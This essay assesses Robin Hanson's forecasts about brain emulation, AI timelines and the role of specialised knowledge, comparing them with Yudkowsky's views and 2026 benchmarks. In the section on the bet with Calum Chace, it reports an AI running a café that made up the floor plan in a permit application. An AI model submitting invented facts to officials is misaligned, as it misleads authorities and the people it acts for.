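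Progress may now be speeding up. Google Research has released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to around twenty times its size, which lets them trace neurons with cheaper light microscopes, and a method that gives each neuron its own colour makes tracing easier. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain might take up to 17 years, with proofreading alone costing $7–21 billion. Schons thinks that with the new methods, about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions.

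A map is only the first step towards an emulation. Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Either project could easily cost ten times as much, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years, until between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

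Other estimates are similar. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a few decades, though one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance of emulation by 2064 at about 50%.

Even a success in the late 2040s might not produce the kind of emulation Hanson had in mind. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be generic, without any one person's memories or personality. It would have no profession, whereas Hanson's forecasts start with copies of skilled workers who can do their old jobs.

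### Which premise was wrong?

Hanson's 2008 estimate of two to six decades covers the years from 2028 to 2068. The early end now looks out of reach, as nobody has even mapped a mouse brain, but Schons's optimistic date and the 2064 estimate both fall inside the range. So far, emulation has been perhaps a little slower than Hanson expected, but not by enough to upset his prediction that it would come first. De novo AI upset that prediction by moving much faster than the older researchers he trusted had expected.

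He was also wrong about why copying would be easier. He thought people could copy a brain without understanding intelligence, but would need that understanding to build a mind from scratch. Developers have since built AI with broad abilities without that understanding, by training large networks on data, and they still understand only part of how the resulting systems work.

Emulation needs more discoveries than the few Hanson listed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scientists don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation must include, so they can't be sure what a scan has to record. Besides neurons and synapses, an emulation might need particular proteins, hormones or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Hanson compared emulation to moving a program to a new computer, but a programmer who does that has a manual for the language, and neuroscientists are still working out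 the equivalent for the brain.

Schons instead compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with engines and metal frames, without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Language models likewise produce human-like text without copying the brain's structure. Hanson's analogy fits if intelligence depends on the details of the brain, but the success of de novo AI suggests that many tasks don't require those details.

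Hanson also seems to have given too little weight to funding. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange from the debate in which he agreed with Yudkowsky that the usefulness of emulation has a sharp threshold. An emulation that is almost good enough is worth little as a worker. Hanson wrote in 1994 that early uploads lacking details such as the hormones that regulate emotion would probably go mad. AI developers, by contrast, can sell imperfect systems and use the income and publicity to pay for better ones.

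AI now receives far more money than brain emulation. The European Union's Human Brain Project received roughly €1 billion over a decade. The survey's companion site, State of Brain Emulation 2025, reports that several goals of the earlier Blue Brain Project, whose aims the Human Brain Project partly adopted, proved harder to reach than expected. According to the 2026 memo, current spending on AI is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and similar sums could bring emulation forward considerably. AI's lead therefore doesn't show how hard emulation would be with equal funding, but a forecast of which technology will arrive first has to account for which one people will fund.

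Computing power matters less to the result. In 1994, Hanson assumed for illustration that a brain running at normal speed needs about 10¹⁵ instructions per second. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly 10,000 times as many. Large data centres can supply that much, and Schons considers missing biological data the main obstacle.

The prediction that brain emulation would reach human level before de novo AI is technically still open, because neither has done so. But it has already failed for every ability that de novo AI has, such as translation or programming, since no emulation can do any of these things. For emulation to reach human level first, de novo AI would have to remain short of full human level until at least the late 2040s, and probably longer.

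How much this result counts against Hanson depends on how confident he was. If he gave emulation a 60% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave de novo AI 60%, then de novo AI coming first favours Yudkowsky by only 1.5 to 1. If Hanson had been 90% sure, it would favour Yudkowsky by 6 to 1. Hanson called their disagreement modest, so the smaller ratio is fairer. His forecast was still a substantial failure for anyone who used his work to decide which technology to watch.

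### What survives of The Age of Em

Much of *The Age of Em* and the 1994 essay is about what happens when people can copy workers cheaply. That part doesn't depend on how the workers were created. Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer who lets someone copy her. If the copy can earn enough to repay the cost of its hardware and still find life worth living, making another is profitable. Copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level that any uploaded contract lawyer will accept, and many of the world's contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman.

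The same reasoning applies to de novo AI, perhaps more strongly. An uploaded lawyer has to be willing to take the deal, but if an AI system has no needs of its own, its owner can keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than its computing costs. Human wages for the same work could then fall further than in Hanson's example.

Hanson also expected training uploads to work economically like making software, with a large initial cost that the seller recovers over many copies. AI companies already work this way. His forecasts that growth would be extremely fast and that people would live on investments after losing their jobs also require only workers that factories can produce quickly. Both forecasts remain untested because no machine is yet a general replacement for human workers.

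Other parts require human minds. The best-known is that copies of a few hundred exceptional people would do most of the work. In the Voices in AI interview, Hanson compared this to the music business, where the best musicians can sell a recording to everyone. AI built from scratch could also produce a market with a few dominant models, but they would not be copies of the world's best lawyers and engineers. Nobody would have to decide whether to let a scanner destroy their brain. Nor would employers look for people to scan, first experts at the peak of their careers and later children, who learn new jobs more easily.

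Hanson's descriptions of daily life among emulations depend even more on human nature. He assumed that people who didn't understand the brain as a whole couldn't change it much, so uploads would keep human motives. They would want friends and familiar surroundings, and would fear thieves who might copy and torture them. Economists and psychologists could therefore use what they know about people to predict how uploads would behave. De novo AI learns a lot from human writing, but this is a much weaker reason to expect it to have human motives.

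Hanson's prediction about how values would evolve applies only partly to other kinds of AI. He expected uploads who liked making copies of themselves to become more common, because their copies would share the preference. The same could happen with any mind that controls its own copying. At present, though, companies and their customers decide which AI systems to run, so the systems that spread are mostly the ones people want to buy.

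### Could AI make emulation possible?

AI is already helping with the mapping, and much more capable AI could help with the rest. The author of the 2026 memo thinks emulation is decades away without human-level AI, and would probably take at least about a year, and perhaps several, even after such AI arrived. AI could take over the proofreading and design better experiments. The remaining work would be mostly physical:

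- three to twelve months to learn how neurons change over time, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature;
- two to four months to test the method on mice;
- two to four months to prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take between seven and twenty months. Schons is less optimistic about how much AI can help. He points out that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry and physics, and that it relies on skills that take years in the laboratory to learn. Scientists might also find they need to record hundreds of kinds of molecule rather than a few.

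Even if AI makes emulation possible, Hanson's economy of emulations might not follow. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of today's advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. Hanson expected typical emulations to run about a thousand times as fast. Hardware will get cheaper, and if its price halved ten times, the $20,000 estimate would fall to about $20 an hour. But cheaper hardware would also make AI built from scratch cheaper, and the memo argues that emulations would probably never compete with it for intellectual work.

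## Is human-level AI a century or more away?

Human-level AI is probably less than a century away. No AI system had reached human level by December 2026, so Hanson's forecast has not strictly failed. But he based his long dates on the assumption that AI would keep advancing at about the speed of the 1990s and 2000s, and it has advanced much faster.

He also made an estimate from the history of economic growth, which allowed a transformation as early as the 2030s. The two estimates were consistent as long as he expected brain emulation to start the new era and ordinary software to catch up later. Now that emulation has fallen behind, they are much harder to reconcile.

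### Asking the veterans

In the summer of 2012 Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a conference that probability specialists had founded so that they would have somewhere to publish. When he had presented similar work at the main AI conference in 1991, a questioner had asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. The program that impressed him most in 2012 generated sentences describing short videos. Human judges checked 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence. They found that the sentence was true in 26.7% of the pairs and described an important event in the video in only 7.9%. Hanson still called this "actually pretty impressive", given how hard the problem was.

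The conference made him wonder what share of the distance from early-1990s AI to human ability the field had covered. For the probability-based work he knew best, he guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question.

| Year | Who answered | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of speed |
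|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability-based AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint solving | Past human level before the period began | No answer |
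| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | About 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large data sets | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
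| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Peter Norvig of Google gave no percentage but told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, though answering deeper questions was still far off.

The sample was small and informal, and the answers were rough impressions. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress in language, but one gave twice the other's figure. Hanson sensibly asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that researchers couldn't look back, pick out whatever had gone well and call that the field. But a new approach that cut across the old subfields would hardly show up in the answers.

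To turn an answer into a date, Hanson assumed that progress would continue at the same average speed. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remained in 2012. At 10%, it takes 200 years, of which 180 remained. Cardie's answer of 20% implied another 80 years, and Dollar's figure for robotic grasping implied nearly 2,000. From the typical answers, Hanson concluded that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

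AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* repeated the calculation with all of Hanson's answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same method gave a median of 36 years when applied to 107 answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those researchers also estimated directly when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median estimate was the same year, 2056.

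Hanson suggested that one reason for the difference was that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. He was partly right. The 2016 survey had only eight such veterans, and their answers implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years' experience implied 24. AI Impacts considered two explanations. Veterans may have been more realistic because they had seen more hopes fail. Or, if most of the progress was recent, a veteran's twenty-year average would include many slow early years and make future progress look slower than it was likely to be.

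Hanson trusted veteran researchers over people who simply named a date because, he argued in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, people think about distant, general subjects in a simplified way and overlook the obstacles. Someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day and still be unsure whether their present relationship will survive the week. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a few hard problems knows what still doesn't work. Hanson also pointed out that researchers in one survey gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, although the job losses should follow fairly soon after computers reach that point.

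These are good reasons to distrust a casual answer of "50 years", but they don't show that progress will keep its old speed. In the same interview, Hanson said that past experience would stop being relevant if the field's "regime" (its kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives) changed, which was already happening at the time.

### What a little acceleration does

The three people who noticed no change in speed, including Hanson, all answered in 2012. From July 2015 on, everyone who mentioned speed said progress had sped up, and they dated the change to between 2011 and 2013, when deep learning began to work well. The later answers to Hanson's survey therefore reflected the start of the boom, but he had already based his estimate on the earlier ones.

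Even a modest acceleration would have shortened his estimate enormously. Suppose that the speed of progress grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, and that a field covers a share *f* of the distance in its first 20 years. The number of years remaining is then

(1/*g*) × ln(1 + (e^(20*g*) − 1)/*f*) − 20.

| Yearly growth in speed | Progress in the second decade compared with the first | Years left from 2012 if 1% done | If 5% done | If 10% done |
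|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 1,980 | 380 | 180 |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 127 | 75 | 54 |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 45 | 29 | 22 |
| 15% | 4.5 times | 30 | 20 | 15 |

With 10% annual growth, an answer of 5% puts human-level AI in about 2041, and with 15% in about 2032. A veteran might well have noticed acceleration that strong, so the answers from 2012 are some evidence against these early dates. But with 3% growth, the field would have covered about 2.1 percentage points of the 5% in the first decade and 2.9 in the second. Nobody could reliably notice that difference when estimating a whole field's progress, yet it cuts the wait from 380 years to 75. So the lack of noticeable acceleration was never enough to support a forecast of several centuries.

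Critics have also objected that the method doesn't account for how quickly the resources for AI research were growing. By their estimate, the computing power available to researchers rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years before the survey. If that increase produced 5% of the progress needed for human-level AI, the remaining 95% would take 19 more such increases, or 10⁵⁷ times as much computing power. A more careful calculation, which uses the median of 372 years and allows for economic growth, gives about 10⁵³. The largest training run would then need about 10⁷⁶ operations, compared with roughly 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020.

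That is far more computation than evolution could have used to produce human brains, and more than the laws of physics would allow on Earth. The critics concluded that as resources grow, the last part of the progress toward human-level AI must go much faster than the first. Their argument works best if computing power is the main obstacle, because more computers might not help much if researchers lack some essential idea.

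Hanson knew that computing power was growing exponentially, but he didn't expect this to produce exponential progress. In a 2016 review of a book on automation, he argued that technology could improve exponentially while machines took over jobs at a fairly constant rate. A reader of the review commented that "exponential" means little without a doubling time, since the stock market has also grown exponentially for a century at less than 10% a year.

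So Hanson's view could be that every thousandfold increase in computing power produces about the same small step. Even then, the date depends on how fast computing power grows, and growth sped up after 2012. The podcast host Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that the world's available supply has been tripling every year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes a little over six years instead of twenty. The 19 remaining steps would then take about 120 years, and the nine steps left after an answer of 10% about 57. This correction alone shortens the wait under Hanson's method by roughly two-thirds, even if AI gets no easier as it advances.

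### A date from the history of growth

Hanson's other method used economic history instead of AI research. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the figures come mainly from estimates of population, which rose with output when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

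He treated history as a few growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time, and combined them with a formula economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. If *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old and new modes, their combined output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the change between modes more sudden, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because the two competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, because those two complemented each other.

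| Mode | Time for output to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years when fully established, about 15 years in 2000 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and a fully established industrial economy would grow about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next change increased growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

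Hanson guessed when this might happen by assuming that the industrial mode would last about as many doublings as an earlier one. He also used animal brains as a precedent, since the largest brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. His answer depended heavily on which precedent he chose and how he counted doublings.

| How Hanson counted | Next mode, judged by earlier economic modes | Judged by brain growth |
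|---|---|---|
| Modes simply added together | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Modes joined by the formula | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| As above, but counting only each mode's own growth while it was dominant | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed before he finished the revision. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson wrote that a count based on hunting and farming made the next change "already overdue", while one based on brains pointed to about 2075. His other forecasts varied just as much. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he said the change might come "within the next 50 years or so". That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he published a different model, based on the supply of investment, which suggested a wait of about a century and a half.

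Hanson tested the growth-mode model using only data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version with the formula, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it predicted that industry would become dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the doubling time was almost unchanged, and Hanson concluded that the model was less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

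This conclusion is reasonable, and it applies with more force to the next change. There have been only two changes between economic modes, and the model doesn't explain why a mode should last for seven doublings or sixteen. When Hanson repeated in *Testing My Growth Model* that the change should come "within a century or so", a reader complained that this was hardly a prediction, because anyone who remembered it would be dead by the time it could be proved wrong.

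The model also doesn't specify what would cause the next growth mode. Hanson thought emulation was the most likely cause, and that it would greatly speed up work on ordinary AI. He reasoned that at the current rate of growth, the world economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings of work on ordinary AI would remain, but an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

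Hanson's estimate of centuries therefore assumed that progress would continue at its present pace. If ordinary AI can itself bring about the next growth mode, nothing else has to come first and speed up AI research, and his two methods give different dates for the same event. The growth model allows it in the 2030s or the 2070s, while the typical survey answers put it between 2192 and 2392. Events since 2012 have counted against the survey answers, but they haven't yet confirmed the growth model, because the world economy hasn't moved into a faster mode.

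### What AI can do in 2026

If AI covered 5–10% of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012, the straight-line method implies that it should have covered 8.5–17% by 2026. No one can measure the true figure, but one that low is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results.

In 2012 the best program for describing short videos was right about a quarter of the time. This is now an ordinary use of general-purpose AI models. AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, it was an ordinary language model and used no mathematical software. It worked through the possible ways to disprove the conjecture until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A mathematician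 had started on the same approach but gave up because it was so laborious.

Wiblin was cautious about this result in July, and said he was a little surprised that AI hadn't already achieved more in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI "seems to have solved" one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. More than a thousand published AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems.

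Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025 he also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Hanson was one of many forecasters who expected slow progress, though most of the others were wrong by years or decades rather than centuries.

Hanson said in 2019 that people who saw a machine master one difficult task tended to think it could soon do everything, as researchers in the 1960s had thought about chess, while experienced researchers could list all the ways the task had been made easier. That would be a fair reply to the mathematical results. One example from his own survey is constraint solving, where computers had passed human ability by the early 1990s without coming close to human-level AI. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines because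 a computer can often check an answer, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because it covers many kinds of paid work. It tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers have completed for money, and measures how often reviewers judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for two other leading models.

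Extending those two scores in a straight line, as Hanson did with his survey, would put AI at 100% in about July 2028. That forecast would be no more trustworthy than his, because the remaining projects are probably the harder ones. Even a perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level AI, because the index covers separate projects done on a computer and leaves out physical work and jobs that require managing things for months.

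AI is still much weaker at that kind of job. Wiblin describes Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Leading models finish with around $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. In another test, AA-Briefcase, models attempt a month's worth of office work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. In July 2026 the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

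On shorter and clearer office tasks, by contrast, AI graders preferred a human professional's answer less than 5% of the time. Wiblin thinks the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work may be the biggest uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. He knows of no test that shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### The bet with Calum Chace

Hanson was confident enough in his long timelines to offer a bet on them. In 2016 the writer Calum Chace argued in *The Economic Singularity* that within a few decades most people would be unable to earn a living by working. Chace quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who had said in May 2015 that he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson responded by offering Chace 50-to-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" within ten years, his $5,000 against Chace's $100.

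Chace accepted in the comments and joked that Hanson was really betting against Hinton. They agreed on a deadline of 23 July 2026. Hanson thought they could rely on each other's honesty, but agreed when Chace suggested David Wood, whom they both knew, as an impartial judge.

The deadline has passed, and there seems to be no public record of how they settled the bet, but by its wording, Hanson should have won. That same month, Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where the research company Andon Labs had put an AI in charge. It hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and applied for permission to put tables outside, but made up the café's floor plan for the application. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. When fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it bought canned ones for the sandwiches. A person with full human common sense wouldn't make all of these mistakes.

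Chace could reasonably say that a machine able to hire staff and deal with Swedish officials has a lot of common sense. That might have been enough for Hinton's original prediction, which didn't mention "full human level". A reader of the blog pointed out this difference in 2016, and added that AI might greatly affect the economy without reaching full human level.

Winning the bet would be only weak evidence for Hanson's view. At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Hanson if he thought his chance of losing was below 1 in 51, or about 2%, and for Chace if he thought it was higher. Someone who was 97% sure that Hanson would win should still have taken Chace's side, for an average gain of $53. If Chace put Hanson's chance of losing at 3% and Hanson put it at 1%, a win for Hanson would be only slightly more likely under his own view (99%) than under Chace's (97%).

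### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Most people who now publish forecasts expect human-level AI within a few years or decades, although they define it differently. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. He uses the term for an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This is a lower standard than matching the best human experts, and it doesn't require the agent to do physical work.

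Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has a stricter definition, which requires a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected a system meeting his definition within two or three years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, is much more sceptical. His median date for full automation is 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Full automation would normally include nearly all physical work, so it is close to the definition of human-level AI that applies to Hanson. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself so quickly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts that chance above 50%.

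Wiblin focuses on an earlier step, the full automation of AI research. He would be shocked if it happened in 2026, can imagine it in 2027 and finds 2028 plausible, but he thinks it could also take until the mid-2030s. He says opinion in the AI industry on when superintelligence will arrive ranges from 2028 to 15, 20 or 25 years from now.

All these forecasts call for caution, because executives of AI companies benefit when people expect rapid progress and opinion in the field changes quickly. In early 2026 Wiblin published an explanation of why experts' timelines had been getting longer, but then found that they were getting shorter again. However, when Todd compared recent forecasts with events, he found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. If Hassabis is wrong by the same factor, human-level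 AI would take at most nine years rather than his two or three. This stretches a pattern found in short-term forecasts, but even if his error were far larger, human-level AI would still arrive well before Hanson's date.

Hanson's 2012 estimate of "at least a century" means 2112 at the earliest. Erdil, a sceptic by current standards, expects full automation about 70 years before that. In 2019 Hanson considered a case in which AI was equally likely to arrive in any year and the average wait was two centuries. That gives a chance of half a percent a year, or about 10% by 2040, and he thought even this was too high. If Erdil's median is right, human-level AI will therefore arrive at a time to which Hanson's view gave a chance of about 10% at most, which is at least 3.3 bits of surprise. The researchers surveyed in 2016, whose median was 2056, would be much less surprised.

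### What could still rescue a long date

Progress would most obviously slow down if computing power stopped growing so quickly. AI companies have expanded partly by buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, games and other computers. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by about 2030, after which it can grow only as fast as factories can produce more. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips is rising by about 20% a year. If computing power grew at that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 38 years. If, as Hanson assumes, each such increase produces the same small step, progress would then be even slower than before 2012.

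Wiblin also lists essential abilities that current methods may fail to produce: learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations and having original insights. He thinks that training models on work a computer can check, such as programming, might not make them much better at work it can't check. And if AI takes over AI research, the shortage of computing power might keep that research from going much faster. Each of these problems could add years or decades, but none obviously adds a century. Wiblin mentions them to explain why some people expect superintelligence in the 2040s.

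Governments could also delay AI on purpose. Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss a possible pause and a treaty with China in their conversation with Patel. A ban that lasted for generations could prove Hanson's date right, but it would not support his reasoning that the problem itself would take centuries to solve.

Hanson's reasoning is most likely to hold in the fields where AI is least advanced. Suppose someone repeated his survey today and asked veteran researchers how much of the distance to human level their fields had covered since 2006. At a constant pace, human-level AI would be a century or more away only if they answered about 17% or less. It is hard to imagine researchers in language, programming or mathematics giving an answer that low. Researchers in robotic grasping still might, and Hanson could argue that AI isn't at human level until it can do manual work in a kitchen, in a hospital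 or on a building site.

Even there, his long date holds only if progress remains very slow. Aaron Dollar, who gave the figure of under 1% for grasping, was also the first of Hanson's respondents to report that his field was speeding up. Erdil, whose date for full automation is relatively late, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

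## Did AI need many specialised tools and hand-built knowledge?

AI needed a huge amount of human knowledge, but nobody had to write it out by hand or build a separate tool for each field. Developers now train one kind of network on text, code and images, and it learns most of what it needs from them. Hanson was right that knowledge and computing power matter a lot, but wrong about how AI would get the knowledge. Yudkowsky badly underestimated the importance of computing power, but he was closer than Hanson on how widely a single design could work.

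This prediction is about what makes a machine capable, so it can be scored without waiting for human-level AI.

### A city or a car

Hanson compared the mind to a city in a 2010 post, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. He noted that the land around New York had been worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. Nobody fully understood why the city worked so well. He imagined theorists who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. The story is absurd because cities work by getting a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

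Hanson said at the 2011 debate that most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job, and he doubted that a machine could be very capable without knowing a lot about particular things.

Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He pointed out that chimpanzees do no science, although they share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have almost the same brain areas. The ancestors of the two species separated only about five million years ago, which left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. He also argued that the human genome is too small to hold a thousand deep inventions about thinking. He reached his figure of about ten missing insights by comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it left open.

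Hanson instead attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to language, which let people pass on what they learned, so their knowledge built up over generations. He accepted that language might have required a change in the brain's design, but saw no reason to expect many more changes as powerful. Yudkowsky replied that for Hanson to be right, there also had to be "no master trick to learning or producing content". A machine with such a trick could start out knowing very little and quickly learn the rest, and Yudkowsky expected it to learn much of that from the Internet.

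He also thought a good design would need little hardware. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain especially well, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second while a processor completes billions of cycles. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

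### Cyc

Doug Lenat, whose article had helped draw Hanson into AI, built a program called Eurisko that could modify its own rules. It improved for a while and then slowed down. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge to keep finding new ideas, and in 1984 he started Cyc to fix this. His team wrote common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, they would connect "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". A reasoning program could then combine such statements to draw new conclusions. Lenat expected Cyc to read and learn by itself once it had enough knowledge.

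In December 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected other serious AI projects to import its knowledge, even if they had to translate it for a different design. But he thought that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc would have random strings connected to other random strings, and Yudkowsky thought this showed that it knew almost nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that people would also fail, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word they heard were replaced by a random one.

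Cyc now has about 25 million statements, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and the company behind it still appears to have customers. Those customers can check how Cyc reached a conclusion, which is much harder with a neural network. But the most advanced AI systems don't need Cyc's knowledge.

Hanson partly conceded the point in 2011. He wrote that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format. The first explanation can excuse almost any failure, because a project's defenders can always say it needs more knowledge. The explanation about format has held up better. Language models contain far more everyday knowledge than Cyc, and they learned it from ordinary writing that nobody had translated into formal statements.

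Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but his reason now looks incomplete. He thought that turning words into tokens could not give a computer knowledge. But a language model also receives its text as tokens, which are arbitrary numbers for words and parts of words. If developers shuffled the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well, because it learns from the patterns in which tokens occur together. Cyc's main problem was therefore that it had far fewer examples to work with and no good method for learning from them, rather than that its symbols were arbitrary.

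The result on Cyc still clearly favours Yudkowsky. Someone who shared Hanson's view in 2008 would have expected AI companies to be using Cyc's database, or something like it, by the 2020s.

### One design for many fields

The same system is now often the best at translating, programming and describing pictures, which would be surprising if ability came mostly from specialised tools. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text, and developers now also use it for speech, images and code. They can also, without enormous difficulty, adapt a language model to handle pictures. Even the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was an ordinary language model.

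This was already visible in 2020. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computing power. They beat many kinds of more specialised programs without extra training for those programs' tasks.

These results count against Hanson. It is less certain how much credit Yudkowsky should get. He later said he had clearly predicted simple, general designs, but the 2023 reviewer could not find that clear prediction in the book.

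Yudkowsky's belief that only a few insights were missing doesn't settle the matter either. The reviewer compared this to rockets, which are complicated machines even though a few insights are enough to steer them. He was also unimpressed by neural networks at the time. In 2011 Yudkowsky mocked people who were excited that a network could learn to do something without anyone knowing how it worked, "as if your ignorance of how they worked" made them work better.

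Yudkowsky gets less credit for this result because his prediction was vague. If, to use invented numbers, Hanson's view gave a 10% chance that one simple kind of network would work across so many fields, and Yudkowsky's gave 30%, the result favours Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. It would have favoured someone who had clearly predicted it with 90% confidence over Hanson by 9 to 1.

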